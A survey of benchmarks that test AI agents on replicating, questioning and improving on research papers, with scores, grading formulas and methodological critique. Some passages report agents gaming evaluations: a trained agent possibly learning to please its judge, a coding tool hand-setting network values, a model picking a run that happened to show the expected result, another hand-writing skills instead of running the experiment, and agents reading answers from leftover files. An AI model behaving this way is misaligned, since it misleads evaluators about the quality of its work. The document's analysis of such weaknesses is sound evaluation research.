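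Two tasks show where agents lose points. On the first, about a smartphone with eight antennas, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran proper simulations and matched some of the paper's secondary results, but neither reproduced the central result, which concerns how little of the signal the antennas reflect back. The second task, about a device that couples light into a chip, requires 39 different simulations. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. Kimi K3 had the highest modeling score, but one set of its simulations produced no valid numbers. The agents could have caught such errors by checking one small case before running the rest.

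The number of steps an agent took had almost no correlation with its partial score (−0.14). Claude Fable 5 scored 57.96% with an average of 112 steps, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.47% with an average of 373. UniPat AI suggests that early modeling decisions may matter more, because a simulation with the wrong dimensions can run for hours without getting any closer to the paper's result.

### Using replication scores for training

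Falck and colleagues, at the company Inherent, automated most of the work of creating replication tasks and rubrics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located and blacked out the results figures in 100 well-known papers. After the researchers removed faulty tasks by hand, 310 remained. The agent has one hour and a seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU to recreate a missing figure. Many of the original experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

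For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubric without seeing the missing figure, to keep the rubric focused on the paper's claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The judge, GPT-5.5, does see the figure and scores the attempt on visual similarity, support for the claim, faithfulness to the experiment, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity. The final score is the average of these five scores.

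Falck and colleagues could use their 310 automatically scored tasks to train an agent as well as test one. They used 242 machine-learning tasks to train Faraday, which is based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In each round, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The judge graded every attempt three times, and the average grade was the reward. Training then made Faraday more likely to repeat choices from the better attempts and less likely to repeat those from the worse ones. The judge also estimated how much each step had contributed, so good decisions received more credit than routine ones.

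On 68 held-out tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. It beat both models on 60% of these tasks. It also beat both on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

Faraday used GPT-5.5 as a tool for writing code, so the result shows that a small model directing GPT-5.5 can do better than GPT-5.5 working alone. The gain seems to come from the training, because before training, the same small model with the same coding tool was the weakest agent tested. The researchers also tried having Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, but this barely improved GPT-5.5's results.

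It is less clear how much better Faraday's replications really are. The judge that graded the final test was also the source of the rewards during training, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubrics for both. An agent trained in this way can learn to do better research, but it can also learn what this particular judge likes:

gain in score = gain in quality + gain in appeal to the judge

Testing on new papers rules out simple memorization of the training tasks as the explanation for Faraday's gains. It doesn't separate the two kinds of gain, because a habit that raises the judge's scores on one paper will probably raise them on another. The comparison is also uneven, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no practice with this judge.

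Falck and colleagues hid the rubrics from Faraday, which makes it harder for the agent to target individual criteria. They also argue that a judge reviewing a whole attempt afterward is harder to exploit than a fixed test. But even without seeing the rubrics, an agent can learn from thousands of scores which kinds of work the judge rewards.

The best evidence that Faraday improved in quality comes from human experts. They compared the three agents' work in 41 cases where the judge had given Faraday a strong advantage, and preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. Random choices would have favored Faraday in about 14. The judge's high scores therefore reflect something that experts also value. But the experts did not prefer Faraday in the other 12 cases, even though the judge had scored it well ahead. The researchers selected only cases with such a lead, so, as they acknowledge, the study can't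 show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

Some individual attempts are impressive. One task was to train a small neural network to produce a regular pulse. When the training failed, the coding tool started setting the network's internal values by hand. Faraday stopped it and got the training to work. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network toward the expected behavior and then selected a version that happened to show it. However, the researchers picked this example from the tasks on which Faraday had its largest lead.

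A score is weaker evidence about a model that was trained on it. The Replica tasks can still compare models that weren't trained this way, but a test of Faraday needs at least a different judge, and preferably rubrics written by people. The same would apply to PaperBench if a developer trained a model on its public rubrics.

### From matching a paper to beating it

The target in a replication test is the published result, so the test can't measure whether an agent does better than the paper. Two newer benchmarks instead use that result as the score to beat.

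*NatureBench* started with about 5,500 papers and kept 90 that came with public data and a result that a program could score. Instead of the paper, the agent gets the data and a description of the problem. It has four hours, can't search the web, and can submit solutions repeatedly to see how they compare with the published result. The benchmark measures the relative gap, g. When a higher number is better,

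g = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

When a lower number is better, as with an error rate, the sign of g is reversed. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is greater than 0.1. If the paper reports 0.80 and the agent reaches 0.84, g is 0.05, which counts as a match; the agent would need more than 0.88 to surpass the paper.

This makes some papers impossible to surpass. If the best possible result is 1 and a paper reports 0.95, the agent would need more than 1.045 to surpass it. The share of papers surpassed may therefore understate what agents can do, and the share of papers matched is easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested in June 2026, matched or beat 47.8% of the published results and surpassed 17.8%.

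In an analysis of 900 attempts by agents, 45.5% of the successful ones turned the scientific question into an ordinary prediction problem and used standard machine learning. Only 8.3% used a different method chosen by reasoning about the science. Choosing the wrong method caused 45.1% of the failures, and running out of time or computing power caused 24.4%.

Success also depends heavily on the task. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), 10 of 72 combinations of agent, task and condition matched or beat the best human result. Eight of those 10 were on one task, GoEmotions, which involves recognizing emotions in text.

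*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can outperform the code released with computer science papers. For each paper, the researchers deleted the code for the main contribution and left the rest in place. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that performs better than the original. It can submit versions for a score as it works, but the final result comes from a hidden set of tests. Of the 48 tasks, 47 come from papers and one is an original code-breaking challenge.

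To pass, the agent must meet the threshold for every measure on every hidden test. "Beating" the authors means being better on some measures and close enough on others. For a paper that presents a faster way to generate video, the replacement may take at most 96% as long as the authors' code, and its picture quality may be only very slightly lower.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%, and 16 tasks were not passed by any agent. Because missing one threshold fails a task, the results differ from average scores in the same way as they do for full replication. Most attempts with a better combined score than the authors' code still missed at least one threshold. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and on average closer to the output of the slow, exact method, but it failed because the picture quality was too low in two clips.

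A pass is also weak evidence of how good an idea was. One task is to look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is. Most agents passed, but Muse Wonder 1.0 found a much better solution, replacing a long list of values in every reply with two checksums. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that this made the lookups 27% smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving, so Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code.

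A design can also score well despite drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. On a task about scheduling network traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the fastest circuit and got the highest score. But its circuit was also the largest of those that passed, and it can't handle problems as big as the original was designed for.

Agents may remember the authors' public code from training. This helps less than it would on PaperBench, because an exact copy would only match the original and would miss any threshold that requires an improvement. A more serious limitation is that the code left in place reveals a lot about the solution. In the video task, for example, it still names and calls the deleted functions, so the agent knows which pieces to build and where they fit, which the authors had to work out themselves.

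By December 3, the public leaderboard covered 20 models. Faisal put the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 on all 48 tasks at about $1,400, far less than the $8,000 it cost to run o1 on PaperBench.

### Reading a paper and building from it

These tests measure engineering skill more than reading comprehension. *NatureBench* and FrontierCS 2 both give the agent a score that it can repeatedly try to improve. An agent that writes, tests and tunes code well can raise its score a lot without understanding why the original method worked.

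The most direct comparison is in *NatureBench*, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 the papers behind its 90 tasks and told it to follow their methods. Claude came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 tasks. Without the papers, it matched or beat the published result on 33, even though that is a stricter standard. By the same standards, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 21 tasks with the papers and 24 without them.

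This comparison doesn't mean that the papers were useless, because the agents had to follow a specific and sometimes complicated method in one case and could choose whatever they did best in the other. Agents also matched the published result somewhat more often when they happened to choose the same general type of method as the paper (37.7% of attempts, compared with 29.6% for other methods). But the comparison does suggest that a description of a method is often not enough, because the agent still has to make it work with limited time and computing power.

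Only 3.1% of the failures in *NatureBench* came from misunderstanding the task, but the agents were given a task description written to be clear, and papers often leave out details. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The agents recovered most of the results, and the failures came from both the agents' mistakes and information missing from the papers.

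Shortcuts make it hard to tell whether an agent misread a paper or just couldn't build what it describes. One task from Falck and colleagues uses a paper about Voyager, an agent that plays the game *Minecraft*. The missing figure tests whether skills that Voyager learns while exploring help it with new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the useful skills by hand and skipped the learning, so its figure could not show whether learned skills helped. It may have missed the point of the experiment, or understood it and run out of time to do the experiment properly. Its code doesn't show which, but its answer to a question about why the exploration matters might.

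## Tests that ask questions about papers

A correct answer to a question about a paper can be strong or weak evidence that an agent understood the paper, depending on who wrote the question, what the writer had read, and how graders judge correctness.

### Readers who had seen only the abstract

QASPER, an early test introduced in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021), collected questions that people have when they come across a new paper. The researchers hired 25 people who regularly read papers about language processing, showed them only titles and abstracts, and asked for questions that the rest of the paper should answer. Another 51 people read the full papers, wrote the answers, and marked the paragraphs, tables or figures that supported them. The test has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers.

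Because the question writers hadn't seen the full text, they couldn't turn one of its sentences into a question. But they also couldn't ask about anything the abstract gave no sign of, such as a weakness in an experiment. In a sample of 200 questions, a third could have been asked about most papers in the field. One example is "What datasets do they use?"

Dasigi and colleagues also tested the model with only the question, without the paper. Adding the full text raised its score on yes/no questions by only about four points, from 66.4 to 70.3. On questions that the paper doesn't answer, the model scored 66.7 without the paper and 26.2 with it. A model that always replies "unanswerable" would get full marks on those questions, and having the paper seems to have made this model more likely to attempt an answer. The model is tiny by current standards, but a newer test can have the same problem,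 which will go unnoticed if nobody checks what a model scores without the paper.

### Questions from peer reviewers

Reviewers have usually read the whole paper, and they ask about things it left unclear. Many machine-learning conferences publish reviews and authors' replies on the website OpenReview, where test developers can find both real questions and expert answers.

In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) extracted every sentence ending in a question mark from a set of peer reviews. A language model rewrote each question to make sense on its own, and a person removed unsuitable ones. The papers' authors then either marked the relevant passages and wrote an answer, or flagged the question as unanswerable from the published paper. They processed 579 questions on 208 papers and flagged 112 of the questions as unanswerable.

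Authors know more about their work than they put in the paper, so some of their answers include details that a model couldn't have found there. Automated grading caused further errors. Baumgärtner and colleagues examined the 80 lowest-scoring answers from GPT-3.5 and found that 44% were correct.

*SciDQA* (Singh, Sarkar and Cohan, 2024) is a similar test of 2,937 questions that uses paper authors' replies to reviewers as the reference answers. Three LLM judges graded GPT-4o's answers out of 100. It scored 63.4 with only the question, 66.1 with the title and abstract, and 66.8 with the full text, so having the full paper added only 3.4 points. GPT-4o may have scored well without the paper because it had seen the papers or reviews in training, or because the judges accepted plausible answers that would suit many papers. Two of the judges were GPT-4o itself and a smaller version of it, which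 may have made them more lenient.

For *RPC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn paper reviews and the replies to them into about 61,000 questions, and people checked about 15,000 of these. The test has 2,787 questions about 200 papers from 2024. The questions cover what a term or result means, how a method works, and why the authors made a choice or got a result. About a quarter are claims to mark true or false. Models generally explained concepts better than experimental results.

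For the open questions, two LLM judges rate each answer's correctness, completeness and conciseness. The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness. A second score multiplies F by conciseness to penalize wordy answers. GPT-5 got 69.10% for correctness, 67.33% for completeness and 54.93% for conciseness:

F = 2 × 69.10 × 67.33 / (69.10 + 67.33) = 68.20%

score after the penalty = 68.20% × 0.5493 = 37.46%

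With GPT-5's conciseness rating, even perfectly correct and complete answers would have scored 54.93%, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 understood only 37% of what the questions asked. The penalty also changes the ranking. On the *RPC-Bench* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is third of 28 entries on F, with 64.6%, but 17th after the penalty, with 20.1%. GLM-4.6V, which read the papers as page images, scored lower than Claude on F, with 45.3%, but higher after the penalty, with 29.2%. The penalty does catch some useless answers, including one that repeated the same sentence over 100 times, but F is the better measure of understanding.

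The judges are better at comparing models than at comparing single answers. Their ranking of the models correlated above 0.9 with people's preferences. When people chose between two answers of similar length, the judges' agreement with them was only about 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as the judges because they agreed best with people. One of these two models also came first on the test it helped grade.

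*PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses reviews to test critique, alongside tasks on figures, experimental results and evidence from several sources. Its 294 critique questions come from discussions in which the authors' reply persuaded a reviewer to raise the paper's score, which helps to exclude trivial complaints. The agent can search the paper and the web before answering. The reviewer has already found the possible weakness, so the task is closer to defending a paper than to criticizing one.

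An LLM judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest score, 2.64 out of 5. The other models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old when the test appeared in April 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would do. Zhao and colleagues also measured how many words each answer shared with the authors' reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest of the four closed models on that measure, and Claude 3 Haiku scored highest.

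Some of the reviewers' questions rested on a mistaken assumption, and a small Qwen model usually answered them without pointing out the mistake. More tests could include such questions on purpose, because a model has to check a false assumption against the paper to reject it.

### Research chores set by experts

*SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) uses expert-written questions that resemble a research assistant's tasks, such as checking a table for inconsistencies or combining results from several papers. It has 124 questions based on 116 papers in five fields, after screening removed those that four strong models all answered correctly. Fixed rules grade 57 of the questions, an LLM judge grades 66, and the graders check the last one by running the model's program.

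Each question comes in English and Chinese. In both languages, the model gets the papers either as page images or as extracted text with the figures in place. This makes four versions of each question, or 496 versions in total. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 62.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.0 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with 59.9.

On SciDocBench, switching between page images and text changed the score more than switching languages did for 10 of the 13 models. Nine models did better with page images. Kimi K2.5 scored 9 points higher with them, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7 points higher with text. The questions and reference answers were the same in both formats, so these gaps reflect how well each model takes in a document rather than how well it reasons about the content. On RPC-Bench, every model tested both ways did worse with page images, and GPT-5 scored 57.1%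 with them compared with 68.2% with text. SciDocBench tested newer models and relies more on figures and page layout, which may explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues describe three mistakes by Claude Opus 5. When asked for the metrics in one section of a paper, it listed all four but added two from elsewhere. It misread the lower end of a range on a logarithmic plot as 0.005 instead of 0.0008. When it checked a table for planted errors, it found two but missed a wrong average and flagged the highlighting instead. These mistakes don't suggest that it misunderstood the paper's argument, but each would matter to someone relying on the answer.

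The score also depends on whether a model finishes its answer. Before extra training, the open model Qwen3.6-27B returned a final answer for only 323 of the 496 versions, and the rest counted as zero. After training on similar tasks, it returned 461, and its overall score rose from 40.0 to 45.3. Its average on the answers it did return fell from about 61 to 49, perhaps because the tasks it had left unfinished before were harder. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from finishing more tasks.

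### Finding errors in papers

Most questions tell the model roughly where to look. A model that has to find an error gets no such help.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, created a benchmark called CRED to test whether models could check economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Their project had used AI to write 1,000 such papers, far too many to check by hand. They catalogued possible errors and measured recall, the share of known errors that a model finds. The best recall rose from about 30% to 99% in about eighteen months, with OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reaching 99% in July 2026.

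The 99% applies only to papers with one known error, and recall falls when a paper has several. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a model could get 100% by flagging every sentence. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of flagged problems that are real, only on an earlier model, so the 99% has no matching precision figure.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. This may be closer to CRED's harder condition, since each paper had ten planted errors on average. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. A deletion leaves nothing suspicious in the text, so the reader has to know what should have been there. This test didn't measure false alarms either.

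Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants an error needs to know exactly what is wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of them, with a precision of only 6.1%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports much better precision for a system that checks AI papers: people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, or 83.2%. The system found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes, however. Many of the confirmed mistakes were minor, whereas *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* counted only serious ones.

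More recent models have also struggled to find errors in theory papers. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes a study in which the economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory. Each contained an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The sample is small, and the study came out in June 2026, a month before the 99% result. But it is a reason not to assume that the CRED result applies to mathematical arguments, which differ from policy evaluation.

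### What each answer format lets a model get away with

| Format | How a model can succeed without understanding | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, including true/false | Guess, or rule out options that sound wrong | Run the test without the paper |
| Short answer | Copy a phrase from a sentence that resembles the question | Ask for something that no single sentence states |
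| Open answer | Give general knowledge, or cover several possibilities | Grade specific points and subtract credit for wrong ones |
| Evidence location | Match words without following the passage | Ask what the passage implies |

Guessing on multiple-choice questions is easy to correct for if it is random. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest from n options. If it gets a share p right, the share it knows is

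k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 70% would mean that the model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing if they have four options, but only 40% if they are true/false. In practice, models often guess better than chance. On QASPER's yes/no questions, the small model scored 66.4 without the paper, well above the 50 expected from random guessing. Testing a model without the paper therefore gives a better baseline than the formula.

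Short answers are harder to guess but can be hard to grade. QASPER scores them by F1, based on the words that the model's answer shares with the reference. In one case, the model answered "Rouge scores" when the reference was "Rouge-1, Rouge-2 and Rouge-4 recall". The answer was vague but not wrong, and it got almost no credit. F1 can also reward a wrong answer. "Accuracy rises by four points" shares four of its five words with "accuracy falls by four points", so it would score 80%.

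Open-ended answers leave room for reasoning, but also for vagueness. GPT-4o scored 63.4 on SciDQA without the paper, which shows how well a model can score with vague answers. A judge that checks for particular facts from the paper would make such scores harder to get.

Asking for the evidence helps catch a model that answers from memory. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests whether a model can locate an error in a paper as well as identify it. But a model can find the right passage without understanding it. When Dasigi and colleagues gave models the correct paragraphs, the best one scored 67.2 on answers it could copy and 28.9 on answers it had to put in its own words. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since people scored only 39.7 on answers they had to put in their own words.

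### Search and understanding

Suppose the invented paper about discarding training pictures contains the sentence "After each pass through the data, we record the small network's label for every picture." A test might ask, "When do the authors record the small network's label for each picture?" The question shares most of its words with the paper's sentence, so a keyword search would find that sentence, and the model could copy the answer without knowing what the labels are for.

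A harder question would be, "About what accuracy would the large network reach if label changes were counted only after the small network had settled on its labels?" The answer is about 87%. No labels would change after that point, so every picture would have a count of zero. The counts would then give no basis for choosing between pictures, and if the method broke ties at random, it would keep a random half. The paper gives 87% as the accuracy for a random half but doesn't apply that figure to this case. A keyword search would find the table with 91%, 92% and 87%, and a model that didn't follow the method would probably choose 91%. The grader should also require the reason, to rule out a lucky choice.

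A keyword search can fail to find the answer to a question that still requires little understanding of the paper. For example, "How do they decide what to throw away?" shares almost no words with "we discard the half with the fewest label changes", but anyone who reads that sentence can answer it.

This makes search results for real tests hard to interpret. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports that a standard keyword search ranks a correct paragraph first for only 22.7% of a filtered set of QASPER questions. On PeerQA, the same kind of search finds about 64% of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten results. Some failures may come from questions that need real reasoning, and others may come from synonyms or from answers that draw on several paragraphs. In the filtered QASPER set, 43% of questions have more than one cited paragraph.

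A fairer check compares the model's scores when it is given only the passages that a search returns, the whole paper, and no paper. GPT-4o's results on SciDQA show why all three scores are useful. It scored 53.1 with the top three passages and 63.4 without the paper, a drop that may have happened because the passages led it to ignore what it already knew. With the full text, it scored 66.8. Without the no-paper score, the rise from 53.1 to 66.8 would have looked like strong evidence that the model had read the paper.

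### The same agents on reading and on rebuilding

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares understanding a paper with reproducing it. It asked agents to reproduce the calculations in 30 published physics papers and graded their understanding of the method separately from their code and results. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 78% for identifying the right formulas, algorithms and quantities, 43% for code and 21% for matching the published data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers.

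Agents with better understanding scores didn't always get better results. Among the four weakest of the six agents, DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest score for understanding and the lowest for data. A test of understanding alone would have ranked it above agents that got closer to the published numbers, though six agents are too few to establish a pattern.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 claims from 10 papers, but didn't grade understanding separately. The best of five agent setups fully or mostly reproduced 53% of the claims. Agents did worst when they had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper's text alone. Common causes of failure were incomplete procedures and departures from the paper's method.

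The gap in the physics test could mean that agents understand papers but lack the skill or time to reproduce them, or that the test of understanding was too easy. Qiu and colleagues found that some agents described a method correctly but implemented its formulas incorrectly. Such an agent might have made a programming mistake or repeated the paper's description without knowing what each term does.

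Neither study asked the agents about the specific decisions that later went wrong. For the invented paper, a tester could ask the agent, before it writes any code, how long the small network should train and why. If the agent answered well but then trained the network for the wrong length of time, that would point to a problem in the implementation.

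## Difficulty set by what the task demands

A test builder can sort tasks into difficulty tiers before anyone attempts them. One way is to ask the same questions in every tier but give less help in the harder ones. Another is to put tasks in a higher tier if they require more operations, such as opening a second paper or running code.

### Less help on the same questions

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), in which agents run a paper's existing code, uses the first method. It turns each of 90 papers into an easy, a medium and a hard task with identical questions, such as what accuracy a network reached after its tenth round of training. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three agents passed on the 45 papers reserved for testing.

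| Tier | What the agent gets | What it has to do | GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | GPT-4o mini, CORE-Agent | GPT-4o, AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.0 | 44.4 | 35.6 |
| Medium | A Dockerfile (a recipe for the right software environment) and instructions | Run the Docker command, then find the answers | 57.8 | 32.6 | 37.8 |
| Hard | The code, the data and a README file | Install the software, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers | 21.5 | 16.3 | 6.7 |

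Because the questions stay the same, the difference in an agent's score between two tiers measures how much the missing help mattered. GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold adapted to the benchmark, scored only 2 points lower when it had to run the code and another 36 points lower when it also had no Dockerfile. For this agent, the tiers amounted to two levels of difficulty, not the evenly spaced levels their names suggest. In the general-purpose scaffold AutoGPT, GPT-4o passed one more task on Medium than on Easy.

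The 36-point drop has at least two possible causes, because the Hard tier removes both the software environment and the command that runs the code. Siegel and colleagues saw agents get stuck repeatedly installing the same library, which suggests that the missing environment was the bigger cause. A fourth tier with the environment but without the command would have shown how much each contributed.

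Tasks within a tier also vary widely in difficulty. On the Easy tier, GPT-4o in CORE-Agent correctly answered 88% of the questions about text but only 59% of those about figures. That gap is far larger than the one between Easy and Medium.

### How agents solved the hardest tier

In December 2025, CORE-Bench's developers declared the Hard tier solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the CORE-Agent scaffold, then 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. Correcting the grading raised that to 95%, according to the developers' post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard* shows that the Claude Code run cost $87, while a CORE-Agent run with the same 42% score cost $169, so greater spending doesn't explain the gain. Claude Code doesn't improve every model's score, since the slightly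 older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code.

Some of the grading errors came from how the developers set the correct answers. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run would probably fall. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so an answer that differed only in a distant decimal place counted as wrong. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading, and one task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. The developers hadn't noticed these problems when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

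The tier also had faults that made it too easy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks and shortcuts in 20. The shortcuts were answers that an agent could read, or almost read, from files that existed before it ran any code. An agent that found such a file was in effect doing the Easy version of the task.

They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones. On the resulting set of 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had limited its predecessor's score. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent but 95% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the original Hard tasks in CORE-Agent, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and 84.6% on the corrected tasks in Codex, although the change of tasks accounts for some of that difference.

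In CORE-Bench, "Hard" describes what the developers removed from the task, so the label is as accurate now as it was in 2024. It does not predict how long agents will find the tier difficult. The low scores of 2024 and 2025 were partly due to poor scaffolds and faulty grading, which made the tier look harder for agents than it was.

Solving the tier also doesn't mean that agents can reproduce every paper with public code. The developers chose only code that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and asked for only a few results from each paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) argues that taking the papers from CodeOcean, a site for runnable research code, favors projects that are already reproducible.

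Nadgir and colleagues tried a less selective sample of 20 machine-learning and social science papers. Five people worked with GPT-5.4 in 25 sessions, and the agent finished 19 of them without human help beyond the initial setup. But these papers had no verified answers, so finishing a session doesn't prove that the result was right.

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a September 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran a language model on 4,452 replication packages, the code and data that accompany articles in five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy could be an error in the article, a gap in the package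 or a mistake by the workflow. CORE-Bench avoids this ambiguity by including only papers whose code is known to work, which also makes it less realistic. The workflow also goes beyond the Hard tier by speeding up calculations. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

### Deleting the authors' code one function at a time

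CORE-Bench always leaves the authors' code in place, so even its Hard tier requires little understanding of the paper. AutoExperiment, which Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication*, removes part of the code and requires the agent to write the missing part. The task would be reproduction if no code were removed, and replication, as in PaperBench, if all of it were.

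The test uses the code of four machine-learning papers. Kim and colleagues picked out 85 functions that the experiments fail without, averaging 26 lines each. Each task deletes n of these functions from one paper's code. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiments, and the text of the paper with its numerical results removed. It has up to 30 minutes to rewrite the functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes only if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

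The next table shows the percentage of tasks passed with one and two functions deleted. The last column shows the expected percentage for two deletions if each function were a separate, equally difficult problem.

| Model | One function deleted | Two functions deleted | One-function score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
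| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

With five functions deleted, most models passed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the test becomes much harder as it approaches replication. That is true of whole tasks, but it doesn't mean that the individual functions become much harder to write. If an agent has a chance p of getting any one function right, and its successes are independent, its chance of getting all n right is

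P(n) = pⁿ

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.365² = 13.3% with two functions deleted and 0.6% with five. Multiplication alone accounts for about four-fifths or more of each model's drop from one function to two. All four models did somewhat worse than the formula predicts, so a second deletion may also make the first function harder to write, for instance by removing code that showed how it was used. With only 94 two-function tasks, some of the shortfall could be chance.

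The first level is also a weak test of reading, because the surrounding code often revealed what the missing function did. With one function deleted, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task in 85. The paper mattered more as more functions were deleted, and with four deleted, the agent without the paper failed every task. The higher levels therefore do test whether an agent can use the paper, but these models failed so many of those tasks that their scores were a poor measure of how well they understood it.

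### Counting operations

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by what an agent has to do to answer them. It contains 784 questions about 100 AI papers from 2025. Three language models drafted 2,875 questions, and five experts with PhDs discarded the weak ones and rewrote the rest. For each question, they recorded the answer, a difficulty label and the shortest chain of tools that would be enough to answer it.

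The models could draw on several sample patterns. One starts with a score that the authors took from an earlier paper and put in a table. The agent must carry out a chain of six operations: parse the document, read the table, look up the citation, parse the earlier paper, read its table, and run code to calculate the difference between the two scores.

The experts' guidelines base the difficulty label on the kind of work a question requires, not the length of the chain. Easy questions need direct retrieval, medium ones need reasoning that connects several pieces of information, and hard ones need "complex synthesis, code execution, or cross-referencing". Taken literally, a question is hard if it requires code, even if the code only subtracts one number from another. A question that requires following a citation could be medium or hard. When three other experts checked a sample of the data,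 their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but Wang and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the difficulty labels.

The best agent was a system in which a manager delegates work to other agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three PhD candidates answered 200 of the questions, with 16 hours to work and access to GPT-4o and web search. Combining the published scores for each question format gives these percentages:

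| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, 784 questions | 62.9 | 41.6 | 18.47 | 38.78 |
| PhD candidates, 200 questions | 90.0 | 85.6 | 76.2 | 83.5 |

Newer agents would probably score higher, since Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025. The order of the tiers matters more here than the scores, and it held for both the agent and the people. A statistical analysis of the agents' answers also broadly supports the labels.

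The tiers differ in format as well as in the operations they require. Open-ended answers make up 56% of the hard questions but only 14% of the easy ones. If the hard tier had the same mix of formats as the easy tier, the best agent would have scored about 23% on it instead of 18%, so format explains only about 5 points of the 44-point gap between the tiers. The PhD candidates did better on hard open-ended questions (82%) than on hard short-answer questions (68%), while the agent did worse (14% compared with 22%). The human figures are rough because they come from only 34 open-ended and 22 short-answer questions.

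GAIA, an earlier test of general assistants, relies more directly on counting. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, divided 466 questions into three levels:

- Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
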